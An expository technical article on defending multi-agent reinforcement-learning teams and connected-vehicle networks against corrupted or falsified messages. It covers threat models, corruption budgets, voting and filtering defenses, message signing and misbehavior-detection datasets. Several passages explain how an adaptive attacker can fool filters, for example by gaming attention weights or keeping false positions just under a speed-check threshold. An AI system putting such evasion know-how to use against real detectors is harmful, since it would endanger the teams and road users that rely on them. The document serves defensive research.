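# Defending cooperating AI agents against corrupted messages from their teammates

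## Teams of agents that act on each other's messages

Cooperating AI agents are programs that pursue a common goal, such as drones that search an area together, cars that share a junction, or language-model assistants that divide up a task. Each agent has a limited view of the situation, so the agents send each other messages and act on what they receive. This usually helps the team, but it also lets one faulty or hostile member steer the others. A corrupted message is one that differs from what an honest, working sender would have sent, whether because of an attacker, a broken sensor or radio noise. A defense should keep most of the benefit of honest messages while limiting the harm from corrupted ones.

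Much of the research on such defenses uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes something, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into an action, or into probabilities over actions, and is usually a neural network. The return is the weighted sum of the rewards over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return. Partial observability means that the agent's observation omits part of the state of the world, such as whatever is beyond the range of its sensors, so many policies take the agent's whole history of observations and actions as input.

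### FoodCollector, a running example

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, used a small test task, FoodCollector, in which the role of messages is easy to see. Nine agents of nine different colors move about a flat map with a large round obstacle in the middle. The map also holds nine pieces of food, one in each agent's color, and some poison. Positions are random at the start, and an episode lasts 200 steps. Each agent has six short-range sensors that measure the distance to nearby objects and register the color of any food. It can move in eight compass directions or stand still. (A continuous version replaces these nine choices with an acceleration in two dimensions.)

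An agent loses 0.5 points at every step until it has eaten the food of its own color, and 1 point each time it touches poison. Ignoring discounting and poison, an agent that needs 40 steps to find its food loses about 20 points, and one that never finds it loses 100. The team's reward is the average of the agents' rewards.

The agents neither block nor help each other by moving, so they affect each other only through messages. When an agent comes across food of another agent's color, it sends that agent eight numbers between −1 and 1: its two coordinates and its six sensor readings of the distance to the food. Sun and colleagues found that agents earned much more with these messages than without them.

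### The cooperative model, with messages added

The usual formal description of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets it out, the model consists of

- a set of agents and a set of possible states of the world;
- for each agent, a set of actions and a set of observations;
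- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of what the agents then observe;
- one reward function for the whole team, together with a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor.

The problem is cooperative because the agents share a reward, and decentralized because each agent has its own observations. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy for each agent. Each local policy maps that agent's own history to an action.

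Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, illustrate the model with two robots that must meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot observes only its own coordinates, and its moves sometimes fail. Even small problems like this are hard to solve exactly. Amato estimates that an agent with two actions, two possible observations and a horizon of five steps has $2^{32}$ possible policies, about 4.3 billion, and that a pair of such agents has $2^{64}$ joint policies. Designers therefore settle for policies that perform well in training but haven't been proven to be the best.

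To add communication, the model needs a set of possible messages and a second policy for each agent. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, agent $i$ has a communication policy $\xi_i$, which produces its outgoing messages from what it has observed, and an acting policy

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_{1\to i}, \dots, m_{N\to i}),$$

which chooses an action $a_i$ from the agent's own history $\tau_i$ and the messages that the other $N-1$ agents sent to it. Every agent thus observes, sends, receives and acts. Some versions of the model attach a cost to each message, and some deliver it one step late.

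Goldman and Zilberstein show that when agents can exchange messages directly, sharing their local observations is enough for optimal control. Agents in FoodCollector share their observations in this way. The result assumes that the observations arrive unaltered. An agent's policy takes messages as input alongside the agent's own history, and nothing in the basic model marks them as less reliable. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the model in which an agent's outgoing messages depend on its incoming ones, so an error can spread beyond the first receiver to other agents.

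### Predefined and learned messages

A designer can decide in advance what a message contains, as in FoodCollector and in robot soccer teams whose players broadcast their position and distance from the ball. These predefined messages have a physical meaning, so some errors are easy to catch, such as a coordinate outside the map.

Alternatively, training can determine what the messages contain. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet, in which each agent's network outputs a vector of numbers that the other agents' networks take as input. Because the channel is differentiable, the training signal can pass back from the receiver's action, through the message, into the sender's network. This shifts the sender's weights towards messages that improve the team's result.

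One test of CommNet shows how much a team can gain from exchanging messages. Five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 500, must each pull a different one of five levers at the same time, and each agent sees only its own identity number. Agents trained by reinforcement learning without messages pulled 59% of the levers on average, while agents using CommNet pulled 94%.

The numbers in a learned message have no units, so a person cannot check them against a map. They do follow statistical patterns, however. Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined the vectors that their agents sent in a traffic task and found that many were close to zero and the others formed distinct clusters. A defense for learned messages has to use patterns like these or the effect of a message on the receiver's action.

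### Training with information that the agents later lack

Most cooperative teams learn by centralized training with decentralized execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the dominant approach. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm can use information that no single agent will have later. It often uses a centralized critic, a network that estimates the expected return from the full state and all the agents' actions, to help update each agent's policy. At execution, the designer removes the critic, and each agent acts on its own history and any messages it receives.

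Once the team is at work, it no longer has the component that sees the whole team and might have detected a message that did not fit the facts. If every message in the simulator was honest, training also never penalized a policy for following a false one. Agents commonly share a single set of network weights. This speeds up learning, but an input that misleads one receiver will mislead any other receiver with the same inputs.

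### How a receiver combines its messages

The simplest method is concatenation, in which the receiver appends the messages to its own observation and feeds the result to its policy network. In FoodCollector, the observation has 93 numbers and the eight stored messages add 64, for a total of 157 inputs. Concatenation discards nothing, but the input grows with the size of the team. How much one corrupted message can change the action depends on the weights the network happened to learn.

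CommNet averages instead. If $h_{j'}$ is the vector from agent $j'$ and the team has $J$ agents, agent $j$ receives

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}.$$

The average has the same size however many senders there are, and the order of the senders does not affect it. But if an agent receives eight messages with entries between −1 and 1, one corrupted message can move each entry of the average by up to 2/8, or 0.25. Without limits on the entries, it can move the average any distance. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent heads for the average of the GPS coordinates it receives, and an attacker can shift that average by sending an extreme position.

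Averaging also treats an irrelevant message like a vital one. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, addressed this with attention, a learned weighting. Each sender splits its message into a signature $k_i$, which indicates whom the message concerns, and a value $v_i$, which holds the content. The receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j$ from its own internal state, and then

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_j \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i,$$

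where $d$ is the length of the signature. The weights add up to 1, and a signature that matches the query gets a large one. In one of their tests, which resembles FoodCollector, an agent that was looking for blue began to attend to a teammate just as the teammate passed a blue object, and later reached the spot.

However, attention measures how relevant a message is, not how reliable it is. The sender supplies the signature, so a corrupted sender can choose one that scores highly. Suppose that nine messages, including the receiver's own, all have a score of 0 inside the exponential. Each then has a weight of 1/9, about 0.11. If a corrupted sender raises its message's score to 5, that message's weight becomes $e^5/(e^5+8)$, about 0.95, and the receiver acts almost entirely on it. An ordinary average would keep the weight at 1/9.

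### One time step, honest and corrupted

In this example, a FoodCollector map is centered at (0, 0). The blue agent is at (0.6, −0.5), in the lower right, and its sensors detect nothing. The red agent is at (0.6, 0.5), in the upper right, next to the blue food. The positions are invented, but the steps follow the rules of the task.

1. Both agents read their sensors. Red's detect blue food close by.
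2. Red sends Blue its coordinates, (0.6, 0.5), and its six sensor readings.
3. Blue stores the message in its list, which holds the latest message from each of the other eight agents.
4. Blue's policy network takes in the observation and the list, and a well-trained network will put most of its probability on moving north.
5. All nine agents move. Blue loses 0.5 points, because it has not eaten yet, but it is on its way to the food.

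Changing only the first coordinate, to −0.6, makes Red appear to be in the upper left. The message still has the right length, and every entry is within the permitted range. Blue's sensors do not reach that far, so Blue cannot check the position itself. Blue turns northwest, on a line that runs straight into the obstacle at the center, and loses 0.5 points for each further step without food. The false position stays in Blue's list until a newer message from Red replaces it. If the detour takes 50 steps, Blue loses 25 points, while the team's average falls by less than 3. An evaluation that reports only the average could easily miss the damage, so Sun and colleagues measured the reward of the agent under attack.

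Whether Blue can recover depends on what the other agents saw. If several of them also went past the blue food, their messages will point to the upper right, and Red's will stand out. If only Red went past it, Red's message is exclusive information, meaning information that the receiver needs and only one sender has. Blue might still distrust the message, but it can't find the food's true position by comparing that message with the others.

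### Other test tasks

A few other tasks recur in experiments on defenses. The first three below are Xue and colleagues' versions, and InventoryManager comes from Sun and colleagues.

| Task | What the agents see and do | How they score |
|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey | Three predators, each with a 3 × 3 view of a 7 × 7 grid, hunt six prey that move at random | 10 points per catch, which takes at least two predators at once; a failed attempt costs 0 or 0.5 |
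| Traffic Junction | Cars with a 3 × 3 view follow fixed routes and choose only between gas and brake | A loss of 10 for a collision, and a small penalty that grows with time on the road |
| StarCraft micromanagement | Each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent | Points for damage to enemy units |
| InventoryManager | Ten distributors, each of which sees only its own customers' orders, restock three products | A penalty for any mismatch between stock and demand |

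The tasks differ in how much the agents' information overlaps. In InventoryManager, all customers draw on the same underlying pattern of demand, so each distributor's report is partly redundant. In Traffic Junction, a car that no other car can see may be the only source of information about its position. Communication also greatly reduced collisions in the original version of Traffic Junction, where Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded them in 1.6% of episodes with their best CommNet model, against 9.4% for the same type of network without messages.

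### Where a defense can intervene

Blue could ignore every message, which would protect it from false reports but lose all the benefits of communication. Authentication can establish that a message came from Red and that nobody altered it on the way, but it does not help if Red's sensor is broken or an intruder controls Red. A detector can flag messages that look unlike honest ones, and a second network can try to reconstruct what the sender should have sent. A receiver that averages messages can instead use a median or another rule that limits the influence of extreme values, and it can discount messages that conflict with its own observations. Designers can also include altered messages in training so that the policy learns to depend less on any one message. Another method computes an action from each of many small subsets of the messages and takes a vote, which makes it possible to prove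 properties of the result under stated conditions. When agents can choose their partners, as vehicles that share sensor data can, the receiver may also decide whose data to use before combining any.

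## Deciding which attacks a defense must withstand

A threat model describes what an attacker or a fault can do to the messages. In the example above, one report was wrong in one coordinate, but an attacker might also alter several messages at every step after studying how Blue reacts. The designer has to choose a threat model before choosing a defense, because a defense that works against one kind of corruption can fail against another. The threat model also has to limit the corruption, because if every message could be false at every step, Blue would do best to ignore them all.

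### How many messages, and how often

The corruption budget $C$ is the largest number of corrupted messages the designer assumes an agent will receive in one time step. Sun and colleagues let the attacker change fewer than half of the $N-1$ messages an agent receives, so $C < (N-1)/2$. Blue receives eight messages, so $C$ can be at most 3. Sun and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that every channel takes effort to attack and that hardware failures usually affect only a limited share of the messages. The argument is weaker for a team whose agents all run the same software, since one security flaw might expose them all.

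Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, instead gave the attacker a fixed probability $p$ of changing each message, so the number of corrupted messages varies. If $p$ is 0.3 and the changes are independent, an agent with four teammates gets two or more corrupted messages in about 35% of steps. In those steps, a defense designed for $C=1$ would face more corruption than it allows for.

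Underestimating the number of corrupted agents can make a defense much less effective. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, tested a filter that gives less weight to messages it rates as probably untruthful. Each agent saw a small patch of a picture, exchanged encoded observations with the others, and decided whether the picture showed an airplane or a car. With two corrupted senders in a team of eight, the honest agents were right 74.8% of the time when the filter was set to allow for two, but only 57.8% when it was set to allow for one. Random guessing would give about 50%. Overestimating the number did little harm in this test. With one corrupted sender, accuracy was 76.8% when the filter allowed for one and 75.1% when it allowed for three.

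The designer must also decide whether to assume that the same senders stay corrupted. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) makes this assumption because an attacker who has taken over a sensor has little reason to give it up. A receiver can then use past errors to learn which senders to distrust. Sun and colleagues' budget, however, applies to each step separately, so the attacker may switch senders between steps, and a sender's good record doesn't prove that its next message is uncorrupted.

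An attacker may also attack only at chosen moments to avoid notice. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) altered messages to one car at a time in a large version of Traffic Junction, where the cars shared their observations. Attacks on about a quarter of the time steps raised the average number of collisions per episode from 0.14 to more than 13. A defense that looks for constant interference could miss such an attack.

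### How far a message can change

Much of the research on attacks against neural networks assumes that the attacker makes only small changes. If $m$ is the honest message and $\hat m$ the corrupted one, the assumption is

$$\lVert \hat m - m \rVert_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the limit and the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ measures the size of the change. For $p=2$ it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and for $p=\infty$ it is the largest change in any single entry.

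Red's false coordinate falls outside such a model. The change from 0.6 to −0.6 has size 1.2 by either measure, so a defense built for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ isn't guaranteed to stop it. Within that limit, an attacker could move the food's reported position only slightly, and Blue would still head for the upper right.

The norm also does not track changes in meaning when messages contain words. Suppose that a message encodes each word as a list of zeros with a single 1. Replacing "left" with either "right" or a harmless synonym changes two entries by 1, a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Sun and colleagues add two examples of large but realistic changes, a patch pasted onto an image and a signal shifted by a few bits. Their threat model limits only how many messages an attacker can alter. In FoodCollector, where each message has eight entries, an attacker who can alter two messages ($C=2$)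 can set 16 of the policy's 157 inputs to any value.

However, assuming that an attacker can change a few messages without limit does not cover every small-norm attack. Slight radio noise in all eight of Blue's messages satisfies the small-norm assumption but exceeds any budget of fewer than eight messages, so a designer who expects both kinds of corruption has to plan for both.

### Who alters the message, and who receives it

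An attacker can change a message on the channel or take over the agent that sends it. Fawzi and colleagues use the same mathematics for both, since the receiver gets a wrong value either way. The difference still matters when choosing a defense, because a cryptographic signature exposes only tampering on the channel. *Decentralized Secure State-Tracking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) covers an intermediate case, in which an attacker falsifies a node's sensor readings while the node still runs its algorithm correctly. The node's messages would have valid signatures even though their content was false.

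Standen and colleagues distinguish altering existing messages from injecting new ones. Injection undermines any defense that counts senders. An attacker who can invent ten teammates can outnumber Blue's eight real ones, so a limit on $C$ offers little protection unless the receiver can tell which senders are real.

They also distinguish attacks on a single victim from broadcast attacks, which reach the whole team. If an attacker alters only Blue's copy of Red's message, another agent still has the true version, and Blue could ask for it. If Red broadcasts a false position, all the copies match, so comparing them doesn't expose the error. A single-victim attack is still a demanding test because the attacker can tailor the messages to the victim's situation.

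### What the attacker knows

Mitchell and colleagues sort corrupted senders into four types by their knowledge of the team. The examples here apply the types to FoodCollector.

- A faulty sender has no aim. Red's position sensor might be broken and produce random coordinates.
- A naive sender knows how the honest agents encode messages and choose actions, and tries to mislead them, but does not expect a filter. Red might send an extreme position far outside the map.
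- A cautious sender suspects that there is a filter but doesn't know how it works, so it keeps its messages within the normal range. Red might send (−0.6, 0.5), a perfectly possible position.
- An omniscient sender knows the filter and optimizes against it. If Blue rejects positions more than 0.3 away from other agents' reports, Red might shift the food by 0.29.

The omniscient type corresponds to what other work calls an adaptive attacker. In the picture task, with one corrupted sender in a team of six, the honest agents had the following accuracy:

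| | No corrupted sender | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | same as naive |
| With the filter | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

Without a filter, the faulty sender did little harm, while the naive one left its teammates doing no better than guessing. A designer who tested only random faults would have concluded that the team needed no defense, and one who tested only naive and cautious senders would have overestimated how well the filter worked.

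Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter with a negligible effect on honest teams can reliably catch every omniscient sender, because such a sender can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. Making the messages more similar usually limits the harm the sender can do, so the researchers judge a filter by the damage from the strongest attack that gets past it.

*Decentralized Secure State-Tracking in Multi-Agent Systems* assumes an attacker that knows the defense, the true state and every node's measurements. The attacker's only restriction is that it can attack no more than a fixed set of at most $s$ sensors. A defense that works under these assumptions does not depend on keeping anything secret.

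### Why honest messages must be in the majority

Suppose that Blue's eight teammates report the position of the blue food. Four put it in the upper right and four in the upper left. If $C=4$, either group could be lying, and Blue would receive the same eight messages either way, so no method of combining them can give the right answer in both cases. If $C=3$ and the reports split five to three, the group of five must contain an honest sender, so its answer is correct.

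Fawzi and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems that change according to known linear equations. A receiver can recover the true state despite any attack on $q$ sensors only if every two different states would produce different readings at more than $2q$ sensors. With $p$ sensors in total, $q$ must therefore be less than $p/2$, so the receiver can tolerate at most $\lceil p/2 - 1\rceil$ attacked sensors, which is 3 out of eight or 4 out of nine. Almost all linear systems reach this maximum if the receiver collects enough measurements over time.

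The condition concerns only the sensors that would register the difference, so the total number of messages can make Blue seem safer than it is. If only three teammates came near the blue food, the other five cannot report its position. A majority of the reports is then certain to be right only for $C=1$, although Blue has eight teammates. In general, a majority needs more than $2C$ informed senders.

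The same boundary appears when reports are unreliable even without an attack. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) studied sensors that each send one bit, signal or no signal, to a center that makes the final decision. "Byzantine" is the usual term for components that may behave in any way, including maliciously. When the attacker controls half of the sensors and always reverses their bits, the reports carry no information, and the center can do no better than rely on its prior beliefs.

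A center that knew that 80% of its sensors always lied could reverse their reports. But the attacker can prevent this by making each of its sensors lie 62.5% of the time. The share of false bits across all sensors is then $0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$, so the reports again give the center no information. Constant lying is also not always the worst attack. Kailkhura and colleagues show that if a signal is rare enough and the attacker does not know how the center combines reports, the attacker raises the error rate of individual reports most by making its sensors always report a signal. A defense that assumes every corrupted message is false would model this attacker incorrectly.

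Some results exceed the one-half limit by adding assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) also gives 50% as the point at which the center becomes blind in large networks. It then models the choice of attack and defense as a game in which neither side knows the other's strategy, and finds that the center can sometimes decide correctly above that point. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) claims exact recovery of a system's state with more than half of the sensors under attack, under certain conditions. The limit still holds for an attacker who can choose any half of the senders and any messages, so a designer who relies on these results needs to show that the extra conditions hold in the actual system.

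### When only one sender has the information

A simple game shows what happens without overlapping reports. A prize is on the left or right with equal probability, and the receiver gets one guess. One sender knows where the prize is. An attacker controls that sender with probability $q$ and, when in control, always sends a false message.

The receiver wins with probability $1-q$ if it obeys the message and half the time if it ignores it, so obeying is better when $q$ is below 0.5. At $q=0.1$, for example, a receiver that obeys wins 90% of the time. When $q$ is above 0.5, the receiver could win more often by doing the opposite of what the message says, but only until the attacker starts telling the truth some of the time, as in the sensor example.

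Now suppose the receiver does not know $q$ and wants a guarantee for $C=1$. It might obey the message with probability $f$ and otherwise do the opposite. It then wins with probability $f$ if the message is honest and $1-f$ if it is false. Raising one lowers the other by the same amount, so the best guaranteed result is 50%, at $f=0.5$. A receiver that insists on this guarantee also wins only half the time when nobody attacks, so it gains nothing from communication.

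Adding equally informed senders helps the receiver detect or correct a false message. With two senders and at most one corrupted ($C=1$), matching messages must be true, because at least one sender is honest. If the messages differ, the receiver knows that one is false but not which. With three senders, at least two name the correct side, so a majority vote is always right. If the attacker instead corrupts each of the three independently with probability 0.1, all three messages could be false, but the majority is still right 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for a single sender.

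Experiments show the same conflict. When Yu and colleagues tested the voting defense of Sun and colleagues, it gave some protection against attacks but performed poorly when there was no attack. They attribute this to its reliance on consensus, which keeps agents from using information that only one of them has. Their own defense compares each message with what the receiver has observed and remembered. An agent that has searched a location and found nothing can reject a message that places the target there. But they acknowledge that this defense also becomes less robust when messages carry unique information, because the receiver has little to check them against.

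A receiver therefore needs redundancy, evidence of its own, or a good reason to trust the sender. In the prize game, trusting the sender means having reason to believe that $q$ is small, such as well-protected hardware or a long record of accurate reports. The more the receiver trusts the sender, the stronger its own evidence must be to overrule a message. If $q=0.1$ and the receiver has a blurred view of the prize that is right 60% of the time, it should still follow the message when the two disagree. It should overrule the message only if its view is right more than 90% of the time.

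The table lists the kinds of defense that can address each threat and the conditions they depend on.

| Threat model | Defenses that can address it | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering on the channel, with honest senders | Authentication | Keys that the attacker does not have |
| Random faults in a few senders | Detection and reconstruction; medians or trimmed means | Errors that look unusual, or overlapping reports |
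| Small changes to any number of messages | Training with altered messages | A realistic limit on the size of the change |
| Unlimited changes to at most $C$ messages | Medians or trimmed means; voting over subsets of messages | More than $2C$ senders informed about the same question |
| The same senders corrupted for a long time | Detection; choice of partners by past reliability | Later evidence of which reports were true |
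| An adaptive attacker that imitates honest messages | Voting over subsets; checks against the receiver's own observations | A limit on $C$, or evidence that the attacker cannot alter |
| A corrupted sender with exclusive information | Checks against the receiver's own observations; trust in the sender | Relevant observations, or a low probability of corruption |
| Half or more of the informed senders corrupted | The receiver's own observations; a smaller set of trusted partners | Information from outside the corrupted group |

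## Authenticating senders and spotting false reports in vehicle networks

Connected cars broadcast their position, speed and heading so that nearby cars can avoid them. This is part of vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, which also includes traffic lights and other roadside equipment. A car often receives messages from cars it has never encountered and may have only seconds to act on them. Published standards therefore define how cars sign messages and check each other's signatures. These checks let cars reject messages from senders without a certificate, but a certified car can still report a false position, so receivers also need to check whether a message's content is plausible.

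### From signing to acceptance

IEEE's *Wireless Access in Vehicular Environments* (2022), usually known by its number, 1609.2, defines the format of secure messages. ETSI's *Security header and certificate formats* (2026), or TS 103 097, comes from the European standards body for telecommunications and narrows the IEEE options for use in Europe. The regular safety message there is the Cooperative Awareness Message, and its American counterpart is the Basic Safety Message. Under the European rules, a message goes through these steps:

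1. Before joining the network, the car obtains a long-term certificate. A certificate is a file in which an authority confirms, with its own signature, that a public key belongs to an approved participant. USDOT's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*, a guide from the US Department of Transportation, compares the American version to a passport, because the car uses it to request other certificates.
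2. The car requests short-lived certificates, known as authorization tickets in Europe and pseudonym certificates in the United States. A ticket contains a public key, a validity period and a list of the message types its holder may sign, but no name for the car.
3. The car writes the message and adds the time.
4. It signs the message and the time together, using the private key that matches its current ticket.
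5. It attaches the full ticket once a second. In between, it sends only a digest, a short code that identifies the ticket. When it hears from a car it doesn't know, it attaches the full ticket to its next message.
6. The receiver checks that the ticket is in date, that it permits this type of message, and that a chain of signatures connects it to a root authority that the receiver trusts. It then checks the signature on the message. The time allows it to discard an old message that an attacker has recorded and broadcast again.

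The signature method is the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The car's private key is a secret whole number $d$. Its public key is $Q = dG$, where $G$ is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve and $dG$ means $G$ added to itself $d$ times. Computing $Q$ from $d$ is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to compute $d$ from $Q$ with ordinary computers. To sign, the car reduces the message to a fixed-length number $h$, its hash, picks a new random number $k$, and sends

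$$r = x(kG) \bmod n, \qquad s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n,$$

where $x(\cdot)$ is a point's first coordinate and $n$ is the number of different multiples of $G$. The receiver computes $h$ from the message it received and checks that

$$x\big(hs^{-1}G + rs^{-1}Q\big) \bmod n = r.$$

A genuine signature passes because the expression in brackets equals $s^{-1}(h+rd)G$, which is $kG$. If anyone changes the message in transit, $h$ changes and the check fails. An attacker would need $d$ to produce a new signature that passes.

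Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl point out in *VeReMi* (2018) that authentication establishes that a message is intact, but not that it is correct. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (TS 103 759, 2026) defines a misbehaving entity as one that sends false or misleading messages using valid certificates. The definition covers both a car with a broken sensor and an attacker who has obtained working keys.

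### Pseudonyms and revocation

If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it around a city. Cars therefore switch between short-lived certificates, which act as pseudonyms. Each car needs a supply of these because it may be out of contact with the issuer for long periods. In the American system, a car can go up to 18 months between refills, according to the University of Virginia.

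A large stock of certificates makes it harder to exclude a car that turns out to be hostile, because the car can keep using the ones it has after the authority stops issuing it new ones. ISO/TC 204's *US SCMS Manager Policy* addresses this with certificate revocation lists, which identify the certificates other cars should reject. In Europe, ETSI specifies a revocation method for the authorities that issue authorization tickets, but not for the tickets themselves. If an excluded car had a week's worth of tickets left, other cars would keep accepting its signatures for that week. Short-lived tickets reduce this delay, but honest cars then have to contact the issuer more often.

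The American and European certificate systems are at different stages. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the American design, which enrolls devices, supplies certificates, collects reports of misbehavior and revokes certificates. The US Department of Transportation developed a trial version with the car industry, and its *V2X Security factsheet* reports that several commercial providers now issue certificates for vehicles on real roads. In the European system, a central manager keeps a list of the certificate authorities that may take part, according to ISO/TC 204's *EU CCMS Security Policy*. The European Commission publishes this list on a website that it still describes as a pilot. The underlying standard, IEEE 1609.2, is also about to change. Standards catalogs list the 2022 edition as the latest, but ETSI's version of March 2026 already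 builds on the approved draft of the next edition.

### Checking whether a message is plausible

Misbehavior detection is the search for false content in correctly signed messages. ETSI sorts the checks by what the receiver compares the message with:

| The receiver compares the message with | Example of a suspicious message |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits | A speed too high for the type of vehicle |
| Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | A change of position that does not match the speed |
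| A map or other local knowledge | A position inside a building |
| The receiver's own sensors | A position that disagrees with its radar |
| Other senders' messages, or other types of message from the same sender | Two cars in the same place |

A simple speed check shows how the second kind works. Suppose a car reports positions $p_1$ and $p_2$ at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, and claims a speed of $v_2$ in the second message. The receiver flags the second message if

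$$\left|\frac{\lVert p_2-p_1\rVert}{t_2-t_1} - v_2\right| > T,$$

where $T$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. If the car claims to be traveling at 15 m/s but its reported position jumps by 150 meters in one second, the positions imply a speed of 150 m/s, or 540 km/h. The difference is 135 m/s. Van der Heijden and colleagues tested thresholds from 2.5 to 25 m/s, and all of them would flag this message.

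Choosing the threshold is harder when the differences are small. An honest car that brakes steadily from 15 to 7 m/s in one second travels 11 meters, so its positions imply a speed of 11 m/s while it reports 7 m/s in its latest message. This difference of 4 m/s sets off a false alarm at a threshold of 2.5 m/s but not at 5 m/s. But a threshold of 5 m/s lets an attacker move its reported position 4.9 meters too far every second, which adds up to 294 meters in a minute. An attacker who also raises the reported speed to match can avoid the check altogether. The receiver needs evidence from outside the sender's messages to catch this adaptive attacker.

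Neighboring cars can provide such evidence. If two cars claim to be in the same place, at least one of them is wrong, and more independent reports can show which, subject to the limits on $C$ described earlier. ETSI also discusses schemes in which several cars jointly sign a hazard warning before others believe it. These schemes take many rounds of communication, and the existing ones are incompatible with the standard protocol for hazard warnings. For some warnings, checking the context is easier. For example, ETSI considers a traffic jam reported between midnight and 6 a.m. on a road in a normal state very unlikely to be real.

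### The VeReMi experiments

VeReMi, short for Vehicular Reference Misbehavior Dataset, was the first public dataset for comparing these checks. Van der Heijden and colleagues simulated traffic in Luxembourg 225 times, for 100 seconds each. They combined five attacks with three levels of traffic and three probabilities that a vehicle was an attacker (10, 20 and 30%), and ran each combination five times. The logs contain about 39 million received messages. All the attacks falsify position:

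- a fixed position that never changes;
- the true position plus a fixed offset of 250 meters in one direction and −150 in the other;
- a new random position anywhere in the simulated area for every message;
- the true position plus a new random offset of up to 300 meters in each direction for every message;
- normal behavior at first, followed by the same position repeated as if the car had stopped.

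The researchers tested the speed check and three others. A range check rejects positions too far away for the radio signal to have reached the receiver. A minimum-distance check flags cars that hardly seem to move. A sudden-appearance check flags unknown senders that first appear close by, but it never outperformed the other checks. The results for the other three were:

| Attack | Range check | Speed check | Minimum-distance check |
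|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | Good | Poor | Good |
| Fixed offset | Depends on where the cars are | Fails | Fails |
| Random position | Good | Good | Fails |
| Random offset | Weak | Good | Fails |
| Apparent stop | Weak | Good at low thresholds | Good in dense traffic |

The fixed offset defeats the speed check because it shifts both positions by the same amount, so the distance between them stays correct. The range check sometimes catches the offset, which is about 292 meters long. If a car is 300 meters away and the offset points away from the receiver, the car seems to be about 592 meters away, which a 500-meter limit would reject. If the offset points towards the receiver, the car seems to be only about 8 meters away and passes the check. This error is also more dangerous, because the receiver might brake for a car that isn't there.

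### Precision, recall and the share of attackers

Van der Heijden and colleagues measured each check's precision, the share of flagged messages that are false, and its recall, the share of false messages that it flags. The minimum-distance check had a precision of 0.3 at every threshold against the fixed offset in dense traffic. Flagging messages at random would have given about the same precision, because 30% of vehicles were attacking.

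Precision depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of false messages and 5% of honest ones. If 300 of every 1,000 messages are false, it correctly flags 270 and wrongly flags 35, for a precision of 89%. If only ten are false, it correctly flags nine and wrongly flags about 50, and its precision falls to 15%. Hostile cars would probably make up far less than 30% of real traffic, so high precision on this kind of data does not mean that most alarms on the road would be real.

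Averages also hide differences between receivers. The range check misses a fixed false position if the receiver happens to be near it, while receivers farther away catch it easily. To measure this unevenness, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

$$G = \frac{1}{2\bar{e}} \cdot \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,\,j} \lvert e_i - e_j \rvert.$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate at receiver $i$, $n$ is the number of receivers and $\bar{e}$ is the average error rate. The sum runs over every ordered pair of receivers, so $G$ is the average gap between two receivers' error rates divided by twice the average error rate. If four receivers each miss 10% of the false messages, $G$ is 0. If three miss none and the fourth misses 40%, the average is still 10%, but $G$ is 0.75. A high value suggests that another check might help the receivers with high error rates. For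 example, the speed check could catch a randomly shifted position that is still within radio range.

### Later datasets and learned detectors

VeReMi's *Extension*, released in 2020, added sensor errors and attacks on speed and timing, again with 30% attackers. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) counts 19 types of attack in the data. A labeled version, *VeReMi_Extension*, contains 3,194,808 entries, about 59.5% of them normal. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that called every message honest would be right about 59.5% of the time without catching any attacks.

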